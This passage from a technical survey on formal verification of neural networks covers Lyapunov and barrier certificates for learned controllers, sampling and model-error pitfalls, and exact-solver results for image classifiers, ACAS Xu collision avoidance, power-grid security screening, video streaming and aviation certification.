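Dai and colleagues wrote that these level sets were "guaranteed to be invariant", meaning that the state never leaves them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, a paper with three of the same authors, corrected this for their own earlier work and for two other methods. The new condition requires one of two things of every state in the box:

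- V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the certified region.
- V falls by a set fraction, and the next state is still in the box.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli's method also certifies larger regions. In one of their examples, each step shrinks both coordinates by 10%, so the whole square from −1 to 1 is safe, but the old method certified only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the square's area. Their method surrounds the box with a larger one that contains every possible next state, and keeps ρ below the lowest value of V between the two boxes.

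The first option in the new condition creates a loophole. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that if V is large almost everywhere, nearly every state passes even if V does not decrease there. The check then succeeds even though the region of attraction is almost empty, so a report that a controller is "verified" means little unless it also gives the size of the region.

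A *barrier certificate* shows that a machine can never reach a forbidden state, whether or not it settles. It is a function B that is zero or more at every starting state, negative at every forbidden one, and increasing over time wherever it equals zero, so B can never become negative.

One of Cao and colleagues' systems starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the unit circle. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. A Lean proof then showed that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

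### Steps in place of continuous time

Machines move continuously, but computers read sensors and send commands at intervals. A stability proof that ignores the intervals may not hold for the real machine. Suppose a cart's speed equals the command, and the controller sends −3x, where x is the cart's position. If the controller reacted continuously, the cart would always settle at x = 0. If it reads x every h seconds and holds the command in between, each interval multiplies x by 1 − 3h. For h = 0.1 that factor is 0.7, so the cart still settles. For h = 1 it is −2, so the cart overshoots and ends each interval twice as far from zero. The loop is stable only if h is below two thirds of a second.

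A proof about a system's state at each time step doesn't cover what happens between steps. If a spring swings once a second, a sensor that reads its position once a second will record almost no movement, even if the spring hits a wall halfway through every swing. If a cart never moves faster than 2 metres per second and the controller reads its position 100 times a second, the cart moves at most 2 centimetres between readings. It therefore can't hit a wall between readings if every reading places it more than 2 centimetres away.

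The formula for a step may also be wrong. For example, a frictionless pendulum making small swings with an angular frequency of one radian per second never comes to rest. The implicit Euler method, a common way to turn such motion into steps, shrinks the swing by about 0.5% per 0.1-second step, so a solver could correctly prove that the model comes to rest. The explicit Euler method enlarges the swing by about 0.5% per step, which would cause a false alarm about instability.

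*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) avoids step formulas by extending the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound how fast V changes in continuous time. It reports that verification is 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. The cart example still applies, though, because a controller that runs on a computer doesn't react continuously.

### A learned model of the plant

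Equations of motion contain sines, cosines and products, which a MILP can't represent exactly. So Dai and colleagues simulated each plant, trained a network to predict its next state, and gave the solver that network instead of the equations. The mean squared error was around 0.000001 for a pendulum and for a drone that flies in a vertical plane. It was around 0.0001 for a drone in three dimensions, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver.

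That error was large enough to make the certificate false for the drone that the original equations describe. V fell along every path in simulations with the learned model, as certified, but it sometimes rose in simulations with the original equations. The controller still brought the drone to its target every time.

A version of the margin rule shows how much of such a proof survives. Suppose the learned model's next state is never off by more than δ, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. If V falls by at least κ·V in the model, then in the original system

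V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state) + L·δ.

So V is sure to fall only where it is above L·δ/κ. With L = 1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.2. The original system gets close to the target but may not reach it. If the model's error shrinks to zero at the target, the proof can cover more. The calculation also needs a δ that holds for every state and command, which a mean squared error can't provide because it is an average.

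Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid the problem by bounding the equations. For each box of states, they calculate two linear functions, one below the true next state and one above it. On a pendulum, for example, sin θ lies between 0.958θ and θ for angles from 0 to 0.5 radians. The solver may use any next state between the two bounds. This relaxation includes the true next state, so a proof also covers the original equations.

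One benchmark in the neural network verification competition still uses a learned plant. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it replaces the equations of a 2D quadrotor with a shallow network so that the problem contains only ReLUs. That makes the benchmark a fair test of the tools, but the verdicts apply to the replacement network.

### Faster checks and a corrected claim

Dai and colleagues' method became slow as the number of state variables grew. Even for small regions, finding and certifying a controller took 8 seconds for the pendulum (2 variables), about 16 minutes for the 2D quadrotor (6 variables) and 66 hours for the 3D quadrotor (12 variables). Each time is for the faster of their two training methods.

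Yang and colleagues replaced the MILP with α,β-CROWN, which can bound sines and cosines directly, so they no longer needed a learned plant. They also used low-compute gradient attacks to find counterexamples during training and ran the full check only at the end. Shi and colleagues went further and trained the networks to have tight bounds. During training, they split the regions that are hard to verify, and the final check starts from those splits.

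| System | Variables in the check | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds | – |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds | – |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds | – |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |

The last column's certified regions are also larger, by a factor of 16 for the plain quadrotor and 164 for the one with a sensor.

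The third and fifth systems are more realistic because the controller has to estimate the state from measurements, and the check includes the estimation error. But the only uncertainty is in the starting state and the first estimate, since the sensors are perfect and the equations are known. The quadrotor's controller is also small, with just two layers of eight units.

While comparing running times, Yang and colleagues found an error in the code behind *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023). That paper used a MILP to certify a controller for a vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. The check was meant to cover every state in a box except a small region around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. The code took a minimum where it needed a maximum, so it skipped every state in which *any* variable was below 0.1 in absolute value.

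The box runs from −1 to 1 in each variable, so the code checked only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its volume. It skipped, for instance, every state in which the aircraft was nearly level, even if it was far from its target. The solver worked correctly on a region that was too small. The original team corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training a controller for this aircraft.

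### Staying close to a controller that works

A designer can start from a controller that already has a stability proof instead of looking for a new Lyapunov function. *Model predictive control* (MPC) plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first command, and plans again. Solving this problem at each step can take too long for fast electronics, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller.

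Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to find the state where the network's command differs most from that of the model predictive controller (MPC) it approximates. This works because the MPC's command is also a piecewise linear function of the state, which a MILP can represent exactly.

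Their example is a power converter with two state variables, a current and a voltage. They designed an MPC that tolerates any disturbance of up to 0.1 in its command, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 of the MPC's decisions. The solver proved that the network's command never differs from the MPC's by more than 0.073. Since the MPC tolerates a disturbance of that size, the network also keeps the current and voltage within their limits and brings the state close to the target.

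That tolerance has to cover all the errors combined. Schwan and colleagues note that it normally covers the distortion from the converter's switching. If the network's error takes up 0.073 of it, only 0.027 remains for the switching and other errors. These include errors in the model, which is a linearised, discretised version of the converter.

Solving times grew exponentially with the number of units and layers, but statistical checks can take even longer. Schwan and colleagues cite one, on a similar problem, that took about 500 hours to reach 99% confidence.

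### Optimal controllers with no margin

Control engineers learned decades ago that an optimal controller can fail on a plant slightly different from the one it was designed for. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is the exact optimum for a linear plant with random noise and a quadratic cost. It estimates the state from noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. If the controller can measure the whole state, the corresponding optimal controller keeps the loop stable as long as the motor pushes more than half as hard as in the model, with no upper limit.

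John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, whose full abstract reads "There are none," showed that LQG has no similar guarantee.

Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and one sensor. Let f be the optimal feedback gain, d the optimal gain of the estimator, and m the strength of the real motor relative to the model. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·f·d > 0 and f + d − 4 + 2(m − 1)·f·d > 0.

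At m = 1 both conditions hold. With f = d = 10, they require m to be between 0.92 and 1.01, so a motor that pushes 2% harder than the model makes the loop unstable. If the designer penalises errors more heavily and assumes more noise, both gains grow and the width of the permitted range shrinks towards zero. If the controller could measure both variables directly, any m above 0.2 would work.

The optimum is exact for m = 1, but the cost function does not favor controllers that tolerate other values of m. Robust control developed largely around this problem, and its methods design one controller for a whole set of plants.

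In 1997 Keel and Bhattacharyya argued that optimal and robust design methods had not accounted for errors in the controller. They took controllers from published examples of these methods and showed that tiny changes in the controllers' coefficients made the control loops unstable. Even if a controller tolerates large errors in the plant model, rounding its coefficients may make the loop unstable.

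Mäkilä replied in 1998 that such fragility depends heavily on how engineers pose the design problem and write the controller down. A small filter shows the second point. Suppose its output follows

y(t) = 1.98·y(t−1) − 0.9801·y(t−2) + input.

With no input, the output dies away, but changing 0.9801 to 0.9799 makes it grow without limit. If the same filter is built as two stages in a row, each of which multiplies its previous value by 0.99, changing either 0.99 by 0.0002 leaves the filter stable. So Keel and Bhattacharyya's examples show that the controller's coefficients belong in the uncertainty set alongside the plant's, but not that optimal controllers have to be fragile.

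### Checking the assumptions on the machine

Enclosing the equations removes the error introduced by reformulating them, but the equations themselves may still describe the machine inaccurately. To account for this, the designer can let the solver add any disturbance up to a set size to the next state and search for the worst combination of state and disturbance. That size has to come from measurements of the machine, and a gust or a worn bearing may cause a larger disturbance than any measured.

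A *runtime monitor* checks for signs that the plant is outside the certified interval while the machine operates. The certificate for a between 1.1 and 1.3 implies that the distance to the target shrinks by at least 10% at every step. If the monitor measures the state going from 10 to −11, a must lie outside that interval, and the monitor can switch to a backup. For a = 0.9, turning the controller off would suffice as the backup.

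The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. With the weak motor, no controller can bring the state back from beyond 5, so the monitor has to switch before then, leaving room for one more bad step. Sensor errors also limit what the monitor can detect. If readings can be off by 0.1, it can't determine whether the distance has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.45, so near the target it has to allow steps that would trigger the switch further out.

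Designers can also test a certified controller on a better model or on the physical machine. Dai and colleagues simulated the 2D quadrotor with its original equations from 10,000 random states in a slightly larger box than the one they had checked. The neural controller reached the target from 9,996 of them, and a standard linear controller from 8,078. These simulations are good evidence about the controller, though not a proof, and they also test the learned model.

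Schwan and colleagues tested a network controller on hardware, running it 10,000 times a second on an inexpensive microcontroller. Each command took at most 27.5 microseconds to compute, and the converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds and stayed within its limits. The network imitates an ordinary MPC without the disturbance tolerance. Because its commands differ from the MPC's by up to 0.24, they had proved the network's stability by checking a Lyapunov function directly. That proof does not account for errors in the linear model.

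## Where have exact solvers made learned systems safer?

The power converter is unusual because its designers proved that the controller was stable and then ran it on hardware. In most published cases, the solver works on a prototype or a benchmark, where it finds a fault that tests had missed or replaces a range with an exact figure.

### Exact error rates for image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier gives a lower limit on how many images are vulnerable, and a relaxation gives an upper limit. Tjeng and colleagues used a MILP to find the exact number for several classifiers of handwritten digits. The table shows the share of test images that a classifier gets wrong after the worst permitted change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each row is a separate network, trained to resist changes of the size shown.

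| Largest change per pixel | Errors found by a strong attack | Exact share | Earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The attack missed few errors when the allowed changes were small, but it missed a fifth of them when the limit was 0.4. It was most likely to miss an image when the smallest change that fooled the network was close to the limit. The relaxations were too pessimistic, and on some small networks they could certify less than half the true distance.

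The solver didn't always do better. On a network of only 500 units, it left about 16% of the images undecided. It ran out of time on 372 images that a relaxation proved robust, though the network had been trained to suit that relaxation.

The model covers every permitted pixel change but leaves out rotation, blur and unfamiliar handwriting. Nobody's safety depends on these classifiers, so the benefit was to research. Several published defences had looked strong until somebody invented a new attack, whereas an exact error rate doesn't depend on which attacks are known.

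### Aircraft that still collide

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. To address this, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties of these networks.

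| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never ranks as the worst advisory | 36 | False for 35 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
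| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved |

The 35 failures revealed a problem with the property. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even if the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report this as acceptable behaviour. They also warn that their solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs aren't guaranteed to be sound.

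A single counterexample doesn't show how common a failure is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimated how many inputs violate the "worst advisory" property. For one network, it found at least 23,547 violations, with inputs rounded to three decimal places.

Researchers have also used solvers to learn what the networks do. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracted a rule from one network and proved it, and domain experts confirmed that the rule was valid and new. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes 125 input regions where a network provably never gives a wrong advisory, and 52 more where it never gives certain wrong advisories.

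All these results concern single advisories, and a collision follows from a sequence of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for such sequences by working backwards:

1. Start from every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, and divide these states into small cells.
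2. For each cell, calculate exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under each advisory.
3. Run the networks on a rounded version of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

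The rounding leaves a finite number of input combinations to run, so the method works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs. But the search covers a system that rounds its inputs rather than the original system. When Bak and Tran couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occurred with the original.

Bak and Tran's model assumes perfect sensors, aircraft that obey every advisory immediately, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They argue that a collision-avoidance system should at least be safe under these favourable conditions, so a collision in the model is strong evidence of a fault. Under tighter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, they did prove the system with rounded inputs safe. That proof would be closer to covering a real aircraft if the aircraft's computer rounded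 the inputs in the same way, but it would still leave out sensor noise, pilot delay and anything that happens between the one-second checks.

### Power grids

Grid operators need to know whether a planned grid state is secure, including whether it would survive the loss of any one of a set of lines. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) report that a conventional check on a 14-node grid takes 0.22 seconds, while a neural network takes 0.00007 seconds. The network could therefore screen many more plans, if operators can trust it.

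In one study, researchers trained a network on simulated plans for a nine-node grid, then used a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to search for small changes to each plan that would flip the network's classification. The new classification could be correct, because the changed plan may really have crossed the security limit. The researchers therefore calculated the true classification of each plan the solver found and kept those the network had misclassified.

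This gave them 1,152 errors near the training data. They added these to the training set and retrained the network, and its accuracy on separate test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test plans with a misclassified plan nearby (within 10% on every input) fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. In this case the solver's findings led to a better network, though some of the gain may have come simply from having more data near the security limit.

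The solver also measured the range of inputs over which each verdict holds. It proved that the network classifies the grid as secure whenever every input is below 32.7% of its maximum, but the grid can become insecure at 31.7%. The proof is correct, so the network classifies some insecure plans as secure.

In another test, a missing constraint made the solver overestimate how much wind power was possible. It searched for the largest wind-power output that two versions of the network would accept, and found 97.4% and 99.1% of the maximum, although the true limit is 92.5%. The solver had set the other generation and the variable load to zero, so one generator would have had to absorb the surplus wind power, which it can't do. Adding that generator's limits to the problem lowered the answers to 90.3% and 89.0%.

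The ground-truth labels for the nine-node grid came from the DC power-flow equations, which are an approximation, so a plan labelled secure may still break a limit under the AC equations. The 14-node study used the AC equations. Its network was 99.8% accurate, but only 1% of the test plans were secure, so a network that classified every plan as insecure would have been 99.0% accurate. The solver found a secure plan that the network classified as insecure after each input changed by just 0.5%. That error rejects a secure plan rather than accepting an insecure one, but the accuracy score did not reveal it.

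### Video streaming and caching

Pensieve is a network with about 110,000 parameters that chooses one of six bit rates for the next few seconds of an online video. Researchers who ran it on recorded connections had noticed that it hardly ever chose some of the rates. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, used a MILP to check whether this held in general for one of them, 1,200 kilobits per second.

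They proved that if the last four measurements of connection speed were all 1,200, Pensieve's network never ranks that rate first, whatever the other inputs are, even though one would expect it to choose 1,200 in that case. Pensieve still uses the rate occasionally because it picks rates at random, with probabilities that the network supplies. The MILP can't represent the formula for those probabilities and keeps only their order, so the proof doesn't limit how often Pensieve uses the rate.

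The solver also showed that in two test situations Pensieve ignores the size of the next video segment. Its decision stays the same even if a low-quality segment is listed as being as large as a high-quality one. In one of the situations, the solver had not answered a similar question about delays after an hour, and Dethise and colleagues got a proof only when they let just the four latest delay measurements vary.

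Dethise and colleagues also examined RL-Cache, a network that decides which files a server should keep close to its users. They replaced its curved activations with a function made of two straight pieces. They acknowledge that this approximation weakens the guarantee, but found the difference generally negligible in practice.

### Training data hidden in a model

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on an answer. Vidal and Ferry describe work, some of it Ferry's own, that treats the forest's training data as the unknowns in a constraint problem. Each tree records how many training examples of each class reached each of its branches, and the solver looks for a dataset that matches all those counts. In realistic cases, the solver recovered the training data exactly or almost exactly.

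The attacker needs full access to the forest, so the result matters most to organisations that publish models trained on personal records. A common defence is to add random noise to the counts. In a 2026 follow-up, Gorgé and colleagues found that this noise reduces the leak but prevents it completely only when the forest is almost useless for prediction.

### What aviation regulators would need

Aircraft makers have to convince a certification authority that a new function is safe, using stronger evidence than test scores. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint report on how formal verification could supply some of that evidence.

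Collins also contributed a test case to the network verification competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. Three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings taken during flight. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see them in the air. The properties come in three kinds:

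- *Robustness:* the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity:* when certain readings shift in one direction, the estimate moves only in the expected direction.
- *If-then rules:* when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

An engineer can relate these properties to the part more easily than they could a limit on pixel changes. But most of the properties apply only around selected data points, and they don't test whether the estimate is right. A network that always answered "500 hours" would pass the robustness checks. Collins presents the networks as a realistic case for future avionics, so they illustrate what a certification argument might contain but aren't evidence that a regulator has accepted one.

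### Making a network easier to check

Designers can also train a network so that a solver can check it quickly. Tjeng and colleagues' two digit classifiers, which have the same design but very different solving times, show that this can have a drawback. *Adversarial training* trains a network on the worst images an attack can find. *Certified training* minimises a proven upper limit on the worst-case error, which also tends to leave fewer unstable units.

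| | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unchanged images | 0.96% | 1.89% |
| Errors after the worst change of up to 0.1 | Between 4.21% and 7.21% | Exactly 4.38% |
| Average time per image | 136 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Certified training nearly doubled the ordinary error rate, but it let the solver determine, for every image, whether an attack could succeed. The training didn't necessarily make the network more robust, because the other network's true error rate under attack could be as low as 4.21%.

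The loss of accuracy was far greater on colour photographs. The largest network Tjeng and colleagues checked had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But that network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered photographs. These results come from early certified training, so they don't show how much accuracy current methods lose.

Removing connections from a neural network can make it much faster to check, with little or no loss of accuracy. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80% of the weights in the neural network for their nine-node grid to zero during retraining. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, and the average solving time for one kind of question fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. On a 162-node grid, the solver had found no answer for the full network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds for the reduced one, which was also slightly more accurate (99.7% compared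 with 99.3%). Operators would have to install the reduced network, since that is the one the solver checked.

Vidal and Ferry describe two other approaches. Kai Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have fewer units that can switch on and off. Other researchers build networks entirely from logic gates, so logic solvers can check them more efficiently.

### How large a network can a solver handle?

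The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. One set of networks in the competition had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier had few input dimensions to search.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two transformer image classifiers had only about 70,000 parameters each, about a millionth as many as a language model with 70 billion. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and the classifiers labeled only about 60% of unchanged images correctly.

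The competition includes a test on text, but the proof does not cover the language model. One part of the test concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when somebody asks. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units decides whether the person is asking if the chatbot is a machine. The benchmark's designers reworded each question in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier checks that the small network classifies every point in the box as such a question. A new wording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

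The designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger models. The filter's verdict can then have a proof, although the larger model's answer still has none.

Vidal and Ferry note that size is less of an obstacle in fields such as avionics, where designers keep safety-critical networks small. They also point out that exact answers on small problems show how good the faster heuristics are. With the digit classifiers, for example, only the exact figures showed that the attack was missing a fifth of the errors at the largest setting.

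### Do the properties match real hazards?

Small pixel changes are easy to write as constraints, which partly explains why researchers check them so often. They can represent deliberate tampering with an image, but not rain on a lens or a sign behind a branch. A limit on pixel changes can also be an odd measure of tampering, since a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets an attacker turn black and white into two similar greys.

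Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to define which changes leave an image looking the same to a person. But they say their method can handle any set of images that linear constraints can describe, including some kinds of blur, and not just sets defined by pixel limits.

Some newer benchmarks describe the change to the input in physical terms. One tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. This matters for robots, but the movements tested are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

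Verification works differently for the networks with five inputs. One network draws a picture of the road with a vehicle a given distance ahead, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This property is much closer to what a driver cares about. However, the proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, so it doesn't apply on a foggy road if that network never draws fog.
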